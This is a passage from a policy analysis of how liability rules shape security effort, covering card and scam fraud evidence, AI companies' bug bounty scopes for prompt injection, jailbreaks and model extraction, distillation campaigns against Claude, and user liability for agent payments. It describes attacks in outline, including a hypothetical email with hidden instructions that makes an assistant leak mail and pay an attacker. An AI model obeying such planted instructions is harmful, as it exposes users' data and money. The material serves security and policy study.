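The harm-share model predicts that a party will take more care when it has to pay for more of the harm. Payment fraud is the best test of this from before AI agents, because banks record how much criminals steal, and the rules on who pays have differed between countries and changed on known dates.

### Cash machines

In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which Anderson calls almost impossible. Those three countries then had epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less. Anderson and Moore say British banks were careless because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

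This is weak evidence of cause. The comparison covers only four countries, which also differed in their banks, criminals and police. Some of the causation could even run the other way, since a bank that sees little fraud can afford generous refunds. Anderson recalls that he wrote about the American banks' lower spending in 1994 and was still puzzled by it in 2000, before Varian supplied the explanation. The comparison that prompted the theory can't also test it, and Anderson and Moore say only that moral hazard "may have been" the reason. However, British fraud was probably worse than the figures showed, which would strengthen the case, because a bank that blames customers for disputed withdrawals has little reason to record them as fraud.

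### Chip cards in American shops

A payment card's magnetic stripe is easy to copy, but a chip produces a new code for every payment, which makes a working copy almost impossible. To get chips into use, the American card networks changed their rules on October 1, 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card had generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. From that date, the merchant paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both the card and the terminal supported chips, or neither did, the issuer still paid.

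Merchants bought the terminals, and chip-read payments rose from under 5% of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. It is less clear whether fraud fell. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, examined debit cards using Federal Reserve data. She separated the networks that traditionally used signatures (Visa, Mastercard and Discover) from those that grew out of cash machines and traditionally used PINs.

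| Fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | $9.00 | $9.10 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | $1.60 | $4.50 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | $1.10 | about $1.60 |

Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell at first, to $6.60 in 2017, and then climbed back. Hayashi thinks skimming may be part of the reason. Criminals copy a card's stripe with a hidden reader and make a counterfeit with a deliberately broken chip, so the terminal reads the stripe instead. Fraud with stolen cards is easier to explain, because a chip doesn't stop a thief who doesn't need a PIN. In 2018 the signature networks stopped requiring even a signature.

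The study has no control group, so it can't show what fraud would have been without the new rule, and it might have been much higher. The data also leave out credit cards. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) relays a far better result from Mastercard, that counterfeit costs fell by 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished installing chip readers. But Mastercard was promoting the change, and its figure leaves out the shops without readers, where a criminal with a counterfeit card would naturally go.

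The rule certainly shifted losses to merchants. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses soon after the change. By 2021, on the signature networks, merchants were losing $7.90 per $10,000, issuers $4.30 and cardholders $2.50. Cardholders' losses had risen even though no rule about them had changed, and Hayashi could not establish why.

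The two kinds of network faced much the same liability shift but got different results, so the shift alone can't explain either result. Merchants did respond to their incentive, but the rule rewarded them for installing a terminal, whether or not fraud fell. The networks decided whether to require a PIN, and in Hayashi's accounts issuers, merchants and cardholders bear practically the whole loss, while the networks bear none.

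### Refunds for people tricked into paying

Britain's newer rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades a customer to send the money, for example to a fake investment firm. Because the customer approved the payment, banks long had no general duty to refund it. Many large banks joined a voluntary refund code in 2019. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to these scams, compared with 17% at firms outside it.

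Since October 7, 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible scam victims up to £85,000 a claim, normally within five business days. The victim's bank pays the refund and recovers half from the bank that received the money. Charging the receiving bank was the bigger change, because receiving banks had generally paid nothing, even though they open the accounts criminals use. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. It can also deduct up to £100 from a refund.

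The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months. Firms judged 301,500 of these eligible and returned 88% of the money lost in them. They rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, instead counted all confirmed scams using Britain's main instant payment system and found that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65%. So the average firm's share of the harm rose modestly, but it rose sharply for receiving banks and for firms that had stayed out of the voluntary code.

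Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of these payments. It compared the first year of compulsory refunds with April to December 2023, before the regulator had settled the final rules, and adjusted for the usual summer peak. The value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year of refunds, a fall of £73 million a year. To treat both periods alike, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which made up about 80% of the value in the earlier period.

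Every firm came under the rule on the same day, so the evaluation has no comparison group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the improvement is how results differed among firms. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23% and some made none. Firms outside the old code, which faced the largest new costs, were also the most likely to describe major changes. One of them told Frontier Economics that the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive, followed by new fraud-detection models, holds on risky payments and closer checks on incoming money. A firm inside the code said that without the rule it would not have taken on major work against criminals' accounts at that time.

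The harm-share model predicts that pattern, but part of it has more ordinary explanations. Firms with the worst figures in one year tend to do better in the next, and those with the crudest controls had the most room to improve. Frontier Economics, in its technical report, also lists other measures introduced in the same period, including wider use of checks that the payee's name matches the account and an October 2024 law giving banks longer to hold suspicious payments. The evaluation concludes that the refund rule drove the fall "at least partially", which seems about right.

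UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disputes that there was a fall. Its data show losses up 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. Most of the disagreement is about dates. UK Finance (2026) counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule existed. But the evaluation had to leave out scams that were reported late, which are also the expensive ones, so UK Finance is right that the evaluation is incomplete.

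Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to these scams rose by 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and cases rose by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which the buyer usually finds out when the goods don't arrive, so late reporting can't be the main reason for the extra cases. The data include business and international payments that the refund rule does not cover, but they still suggest that the first year's improvement may not have lasted.

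Critics of refunds worried that customers would stop being careful once somebody else paid. The low rejection rate doesn't suggest that this has happened, though banks told Frontier Economics that they found the caution test hard to use. The rate is also weak evidence against the theory so far, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed.

### Publicity in place of payment

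Some rules make a security failure public without moving the loss, in the hope that embarrassment or lost customers will push the company to improve security, as having to pay for the loss would. In the early 2000s, American states began passing laws that require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated the effect of these laws using the different dates on which states adopted them and identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

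The design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because states without a law show what was happening anyway. Two weaknesses would still tend to hide an effect. A person who gets a warning letter is more likely to notice and report a theft, and a national company that has to write to Californians may improve its security for everyone. The estimate also can't separate the effect of companies guarding data better from that of customers protecting themselves sooner. Besides informing customers, these laws impose a cost on companies. Anderson notes that writing to five million customers is expensive enough for insurers to take an interest.

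Software flaws are a second case. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, followed flaws recorded by CERT, a centre that coordinates security warnings, and by the website SecurityFocus. Vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment if the flaw was public than if it wasn't. Some of that difference could reflect which flaws people chose to publish and when. A large effect is still plausible, since a public flaw puts the vendor's customers in immediate danger and everyone knows whose flaw it is.

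That danger is also the objection to publishing flaws. At a workshop in 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software has so many flaws that repairing the published ones hardly improves it, while attackers gain a list of targets. Rahul Telang, a co-author of both studies, answered that vendors wouldn't repair anything without publicity. According to Anderson and Moore, Arora and colleagues found that attacks increased at first but reported vulnerabilities declined over time. Andy Ozment, then Anderson's student, found from bug reports that software improved with age, which supports Telang's side.

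British banking offers an unusually direct comparison between publishing banks' scam figures and making banks refund victims. A year before refunds became compulsory, the regulator started publishing how much scam money the largest banks handled and how much they refunded. Frontier Economics found that firms used these tables to compare themselves with rivals, but most mentioned them only when prompted. Banks with poor results did not clearly lose customers. The same firms named the refund rule as an important reason for their spending. Publicity seems to work only when someone acts on it, and people rarely change banks over a league table, whereas attackers exploit a published software flaw within days or weeks.

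### Where the fraud went

A fall in one kind of fraud can overstate the gain in security, because criminals can switch to weaker targets. Britain finished its move to chip cards with PINs in 2005. According to *Chip and Skim* (2012), a study of weaknesses in the cards, fraudsters moved to internet, mail-order and telephone payments, which didn't use the chip, and also made magnetic-stripe copies of chip cards. Counterfeit fraud rose soon after the roll-out ended. In 2025, remote payments still accounted for £423.5 million, or 71%, of UK card fraud losses, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

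The British change also shows that moving a loss to another party can lower recorded fraud without preventing any. Banks held the customer liable for a disputed payment if someone had entered the PIN, and otherwise charged it back to the merchant. The national fraud figures included what banks and merchants lost, but not what customers lost when the bank blamed them.

Securing card payments in shops doesn't always push fraud online. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) found that remote debit fraud on the signature networks rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before chips could have caused a shift, and by no more than about $2 in each of the next two-year periods. Hayashi offers two explanations: American companies already had good defences for online payments by 2015, and, less encouragingly, criminals had little reason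 to move while fraud in shops remained easy. Remote fraud did surge in Australia and France after they adopted chips, but both countries later reduced it with stronger identity checks and live monitoring of payments.

Britain's refund rule does not cover scams that send money abroad. Losses to these scams had been fairly stable since 2020, but they rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after the rule took effect. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offset about half of the £73 million fall in domestic losses. Scam transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, also outside the rule, grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule took effect and is partly due to the spread of cryptocurrency.

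Whether the rule was worth having depends on how much fraud it moved abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracting the £39 million that may have moved abroad changes the result to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the true figure is positive because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That is reasonable, but nobody can measure how much they would have grown.

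Banks complain that the rule charges the wrong party, or at least too few parties. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) attributes 66% of cases in 2025 to online platforms and 17% to telephone networks, neither of which has to refund anyone. UK Finance represents the banks, and by value each channel accounted for 33% in the first half of 2026. But the mix of scams partly supports the complaint. Losses from impersonation and false invoices fell to record lows in 2025, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. A bank can spot that an account doesn't belong to the builder named on an invoice, but it is much less likely to know that an advertised sofa doesn't exist. The platform that carried the advertisement is better placed to find out.

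### Which of these conditions do AI failures meet?

The clearest improvements came where the rule charged someone who could act against the fraud and had the money to pay, and where the losses already appeared in somebody's accounts. Receiving banks could close criminals' accounts. American merchants could install a terminal but could not make Visa require a PIN. Most British firms could afford the refunds, although for one the extra cost was 2.6% of revenue. The entries below are judgements about how some AI failures compare.

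| Failure | Can someone prevent it? | Can anyone count the loss? | Can the payer afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent pay a swindler | Partly; the deployer can require confirmation | Yes, from payment records | A bank can; a start-up may not |
| An assistant leaks private messages | Partly | Poorly; victims may never find out | As above |
| A criminal phones a stranger in a cloned voice | Partly; banks, phone companies and toolmakers each can | The money, yes; which AI tool was used, rarely | Banks can; the toolmaker may be unknown |
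| A thief steals model weights and uses them against strangers | The developer can guard the weights | The strangers' losses, hardly at all | A large developer can, up to a point |

The first failure is the closest to the payment cases. The main difference is that in 2015 a merchant could buy a device designed to stop counterfeit cards, whereas nobody sells one that rules out prompt injection. The British experience suggests that moving the loss can still work without such a device. Banks had no single cure for scams either, but once they had to pay for them, they combined warnings, delays and monitoring. A rule that makes a party pay for the outcome lets it look for whatever measures work. The American rule instead let merchants off once they had a terminal, and a rule of that kind is only as effective as the device it specifies.

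Moving the loss is difficult for leaked messages because the leaks are hard to count, a problem that breach notification laws try to address. For cloned voices, the obstacle is finding the toolmaker. In most of the incidents where Richards and colleagues could identify neither developer nor deployer, the harm involved a deepfake. Britain's refund rule avoids this problem by charging the banks, so a pensioner who sends money to someone imitating her grandson can recover it without anyone identifying the program that produced the voice (a payment that an AI agent makes for her is a different matter). But the toolmaker pays nothing, so it has no more reason than before to make its product harder to misuse.

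Stolen weights pose the worst measurement problem, and attackers also have an easy alternative to stealing them. Even if a developer had to pay for every attack made with its stolen model, and therefore guarded it perfectly, some attackers could use models that anyone may download, just as card thieves turned to phone and internet fraud.

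## Do AI companies first fix the flaws that harm themselves?

The harm-share model predicts that companies take care in proportion to their own losses. If so, AI companies should work hardest on flaws that cost them money and least on flaws that hurt strangers. Outsiders can't see how a company divides its security budget, but many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. They publish its scope, which lists the flaws that do and don't qualify. The scope doesn't show what a company fixes on its own initiative.

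### Who accepts reports of AI flaws

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from nine product lists that the research firm Gartner keeps for corporate buyers, covering model providers, chatbots, coding assistants, data science platforms and others, so the sample includes both developers and deployers. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and the standard file in which websites list a security contact. They collected 168 policy documents.

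The other 96 companies, or 36%, gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Another 8% listed only a contact, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms, whose products may be harder for outsiders to reach. Piao and colleagues suspect that many companies in the sample are young and have put growth first. That seems more likely than deliberate selfishness, since a company with no channel also won't hear about flaws that harm the company itself.

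Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text of these companies' policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of the researchers first labelled the same random 100 passages separately and scored 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The first was Tripadvisor's, which excluded its AI product from the policy.

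A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still act on them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had nothing about AI in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues put 115 companies in this silent group. They classed 46 as proactive, because those companies told researchers how to report at least some AI flaws, and 103 as restrictive. Only seven of the restrictive companies had refused AI reports, and the other 96 had no reporting channel.

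Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much as they do for ordinary software flaws of similar severity. Of the 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one.

### Accepted flaws, sorted by victim

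Piao and colleagues found 140 mentions of particular AI flaws and recorded whether each company accepted reports of them. They didn't sort the flaws by victim, so the last column below is this reference's own classification. It covers seven types of flaw, which account for 81 of the 140 mentions.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Main victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | Developer |
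| Data access (reading another customer's data) | 9 | 0 | Users and deployers |
| Authorization (acting without permission) | 8 | 0 | Users and deployers |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | Users and deployers |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | Mixed |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | Third parties |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 1 | 6 | Users |

Model extraction and jailbreaking fit the prediction. Nine of the ten companies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it, and Piao and colleagues think this is likely because extraction puts the company's own intellectual property at risk. Only three of eleven companies accepted reports of jailbreaks, which mostly endanger people outside the company.

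Data access and authorization flaws don't fit the prediction, at least on a simple reading. When one customer can read another's files, the customers suffer the initial loss, yet every company that mentioned these flaws accepted reports of them. The prediction fits better if it is about final losses, because a company that exposes its customers' files may lose their business, have to notify them all, and owe them money. But a theory that can count any harm to a paying customer as harm to the company is hard to refute. A narrower version, that companies protect themselves and their customers but neglect outsiders, is easier to test. Hallucination fits even that version poorly, since the person misled is usually the customer.

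The counts are too small to be strong evidence. If two of the eight companies that refuse jailbreak reports started accepting them, the accepted share would rise from 27% to 45%. The same few companies also appear in several rows, and most of the mentions come from model providers. The row for harmful or insecure output combines offensive text, which mostly bothers users and the public, with output that can carry an attack into a deployer's other software.

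### Can the company repair the flaw?

The companies gave other reasons for refusing reports. Eight excluded problems with no demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, five excluded problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. OpenAI said such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly."

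These reasons explain part of the table better than self-interest does. A bounty works best for a flaw that an outsider can demonstrate and an engineer can remove. Data access flaws usually meet both conditions and hallucinations don't, which would explain why companies treat them differently even though the user is the main victim of both.

Comparing prompt injection with jailbreaking is more revealing, because the two are about equally hard to fix. Both work because models follow text they should disregard, and nobody knows how to stop either completely. Ten of fourteen companies accepted prompt injections, while three of eleven accepted jailbreaks. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty if the decisions were independent, but they weren't. The flaws also differ in more than who is harmed. A company can limit the damage from an injection by having the user confirm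 each payment, but this doesn't help against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. The comparison therefore suggests that who is harmed affects companies' decisions, but it doesn't show how much.

Google has explicitly separated prompt injections from jailbreaks by who the victim is. In its published scope, Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that a victim can't see and change the victim's account or property. It excluded content produced "in your own session", giving jailbreaks as the example. Piao and colleagues quote Google's reasoning that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

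The first of those reasons is a claim about who is harmed. It is true when a man gets a chatbot to insult him, but not when he gets help with a fraud, because the person he defrauds is outside the session where the attack happens. Google's scheme defines a victim as someone with an account to protect, so it doesn't count a stranger who gets hurt. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through a separate channel, where it doesn't pay for them.

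A published scope also doesn't guarantee how a company will respond to a report. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an article in Security Boulevard, describes flaws found by researchers at the writer's company that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or tamper with what an AI system remembers about its user. According to the article, AI vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem wasn't theirs, because they were responsible for the model and these flaws lay outside it. That is a much worse record than ten out of fourteen. The replies look like the free riding that Varian described, but it is hard to say how typical they were, because the article names no vendors and gives no count, and the writer's company has an interest in the subject.

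Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the companies they studied. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) each made up less than 10% of incidents, though Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave them a good deal of attention in their policies.

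That is weak evidence that companies protect their own property while neglecting harm to the public, because most biased or false answers involve no attacker and no particular flaw to report, and the database probably undercounts companies' own losses. Companies also don't seem to have hurried to protect their property. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say they would accept reports of such attacks. But few models were worth copying for most of that time, so the delay isn't strong evidence against self-interest.

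### When companies do pay for jailbreaks

Some developers have paid for the reports that most bounties exclude. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. Anthropic let participants attack a safety system that it hadn't yet released. A later round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, did the same for an updated version. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the company's ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers.

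Anthropic's customers are no more likely than anyone else to die in a biological attack, so the company's share of the harm would be tiny and its direct loss can't explain why it pays these bounties. Its managers may care about the victims, or they may expect such a disaster to ruin the company too. But the bounties cover only a few kinds of catastrophe and require a method that works almost everywhere, so someone who can get a model to help with ordinary fraud wouldn't qualify.

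Developers have also changed their public programmes since Piao and colleagues stopped collecting data in August 2025. At that time, OpenAI was one of eight companies that accepted reports of AI flaws only through a separate, unpaid channel. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety and abuse problems. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. This condition weakens one of the usual excuses for excluding unreliable flaws, because it shows that a company can set a minimum reliability for the flaws it accepts.

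Much of the rest of OpenAI's list protects OpenAI. The company pays for reports of output that reveals proprietary information about how its models reason, and of ways to get around its controls on automated use or escape an account ban. The list also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm (the victim test) and have a definite repair (the repair test).

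Google's rewards for reporting AI flaws suggest that it does not put its own losses first. Its separate reward programme for AI flaws covers changes to a victim's account, leaks of sensitive information and theft of a model's parameters, but still excludes content problems, according to SecurityWeek. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* lists base rewards of up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take a harmful action, such as unlocking somebody's front door, up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, and at most $5,000 for model theft. If Google set rewards strictly by its own losses, model theft would surely be near the top.

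Prices are an imperfect measure of concern, because a buyer pays more for what is hard to get elsewhere. Google may rely on its own staff to protect its models and need outsiders mainly to test its public products. Even so, the price list is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google puts its own property first.

A jailbreak can also harm the developer. In June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. In the harm-share model, the government sharply raised the developer's share of the harm from a jailbreak before anyone could show that it had hurt a third party.

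That gives a developer a reason to find jailbreaks before outsiders do. It may also give the developer a reason to discourage outsiders from looking, or at least from publishing. With Fable 5, Anthropic has instead invited outsiders to report jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks, through a programme on the HackerOne platform. It has also proposed a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, noting that developers and governments have no agreed one. An agreed scale would make it somewhat easier to define which jailbreaks deserve a reward.

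### Copied models

When someone copies a developer's model, nearly all the immediate loss falls on the developer, so its response should show what it does when it bears the harm itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train their own models on those answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic has since made two larger accusations against Alibaba.

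| Disclosed in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million |

The June figure covers about six weeks and comes from a letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare describes. The September figure, from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), may include it. Both figures come from the alleged victim. But in September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and two other companies. The agencies concluded that copying American models was the core of these companies' strategy.

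Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quote an industry expert who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder." The expert also says that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common and distills its own models. The dispute is over false accounts and violations of the terms of use, which the expert's remarks don't address.

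Anthropic built software to detect signs of copying, such as thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, and tightened checks on the student, researcher and start-up accounts that copiers most often abused. It shares what it learns with other developers and cloud companies, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. Banning accounts has limited effect because the resellers replace them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

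OpenAI's bounty for reporting leaks of proprietary information about reasoning is part of the same effort. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning that could be used as training data, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning.

The company responded quickly and in varied ways, as one would expect when its own business is at risk, but it is much less clear that the response has worked. The reported exchanges grew enormously in seven months, although some of the growth may come from better detection. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) observes that developers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that it is harder to catch people who buy others' conversations with a model. Copying may be one of Gordon and Loeb's cases in which no affordable fix exists.

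So developers have also asked the government for help. OpenAI took the matter to the House committee on China early in 2026, The Edge Singapore reports, and Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill, 43 to 0, that would identify, publicly list and punish foreign companies that copy American models, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS. The vote came two months after Anthropic's first accusations. The White House issued a memorandum on the same subject the day after the vote, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

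The politicians had their own reason to act, although economists would also expect a few companies with a lot to lose to lobby better than millions of people who each lose a little. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the bill, called model extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", as Michigan Public (2026) reports, and he might have been less interested if the copier were American. The order against Fable 5 also shows that the government can move quickly against a developer when it thinks the country is in danger.

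No developer appears to have sued an alleged distiller over these campaigns so far. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets could deal with copying on this scale by companies with state links. It also thinks the House bill defines model extraction too broadly, because the definition relies on breaches of a company's terms of service.

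A lawsuit can fail even when the defendant is within reach of the courts. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI, another American developer, of obtaining trade secrets through former xAI employees, and a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed to make a plausible case that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A developer that can't recover a loss in court bears it, so it still has an incentive to prevent the next one.

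### Who else loses when someone copies a model

Even this loss falls partly on people other than the developer. The copiers paid for some of their access with stolen credit cards and used illegally obtained API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model. Somebody else's bank or business presumably got those bills. The copiers also bought transcripts of people's conversations from resellers, and probably few of those people had agreed to the sale.

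Defences can also harm bystanders. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers when they suspect copying. Any such system will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who then gets worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic aims to avoid degrading the service for legitimate customers, but the developer gets the benefit of blocking a copier and shares the harm of a false alarm with the customer. This externality gives the developer a reason to suspect slightly too many people.

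The larger worry is misuse of the copy. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so weapons makers and hackers could use abilities that those safeguards block. It gives no measurements to support this, and because it wants sanctions on its rivals, it has a reason to stress the danger to everyone else. The argument is still plausible, because someone copying a model collects answers that show what it can do and does not need to collect its refusals.

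Harm to developers and harm to strangers are hard to separate, even in the developers' own complaints. According to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, developers fear that less safe copies "could pull away customers" and undercut their prices. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the harm falls on each group.

The split matters most for stolen weights. A thief who has the weights doesn't need an account, so bans and altered answers are useless against him, and the developer has to prevent the theft. A rival who stole the weights could take a large part of the developer's business, while a criminal gang would take almost none of it and would harm strangers instead. If developers responded only to their own losses, they would guard carefully against rivals and hardly at all against gangs.

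The same security measures protect against both the rival and the gang. Suppose that a theft by the rival would cost the developer $90 million and strangers $10 million, that a theft by the gang would cost the developer $10 million and strangers $90 million, and that each thief's chance of success is as in the earlier worked example. If the developer faces only the gang, it has $10 million at stake and spends nothing on security. If it faces both, it has $100 million at stake and spends $3.2 million, compared with an ideal of $4.6 million. Strangers then get most of the protection they need because the developer wants to keep out its rival.

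No such rival gives developers a reason to fund jailbreak defences. A developer can make its weights very hard to steal without making its model any less likely to help a fraudster with an ordinary account.

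## What happens when the loss falls on users and deployers?

Users and deployers have a contract with whoever supplies their AI system, unlike strangers harmed through a stolen model, who never had a chance to bargain with its developer. Customers can pay more for a safer product, insist on compensation terms, or switch suppliers after a failure. These options can give a supplier a reason to prevent losses that it doesn't bear.

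The threats work when customers notice a failure, know whose product caused it, can switch to a safer rival, and are worth more to the supplier than the repair costs. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on a model and tests it before each renewal comes close to meeting these conditions. A woman whose assistant forwards her mail to a stranger is far from meeting them. She may never learn of the leak, and she faces the lemons problem when choosing an assistant because she can't tell a secure one from an insecure one.

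### Who pays for a hijacked assistant?

Suppose an American user lets an assistant read her email and pay bills from her bank account. An email arrives with hidden instructions, and the assistant sends the attacker a year of her messages and $2,000. She can ask both her bank and the company that supplied the assistant to compensate her.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what the company's agents do on their behalf, including any payments the agents make. Users must also set limits, supervise the agent as closely as the task requires, watch their accounts, and take up any errors with the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded these duties as a change on September 30, 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, OpenAI also excludes indirect losses and limits what it will pay a consumer to $100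 or the amount the consumer paid in the last twelve months, whichever is more. A user on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $240, and only by showing that OpenAI was legally at fault.

The duty to supervise makes more sense for payments than for emails. The user couldn't have seen the hidden text, but she could have stopped the payment if the assistant had asked her first. An assistant that asks before it handles each email saves her very little work, and a user who has to approve forty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

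Companies can't always use their terms of service to shift losses onto users. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* raises the possibility that American courts would refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user. It also describes the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted. Under this law, people may be able to cancel a purchase made through an automated agent if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and a company can't override this rule in its terms. That gives suppliers a reason to add confirmation prompts and spending limits. But the right to cancel helps most against a genuine shop that can take its goods back. It won't recover money from a swindler who has disappeared, and a court might not treat a successful attack as an "error".

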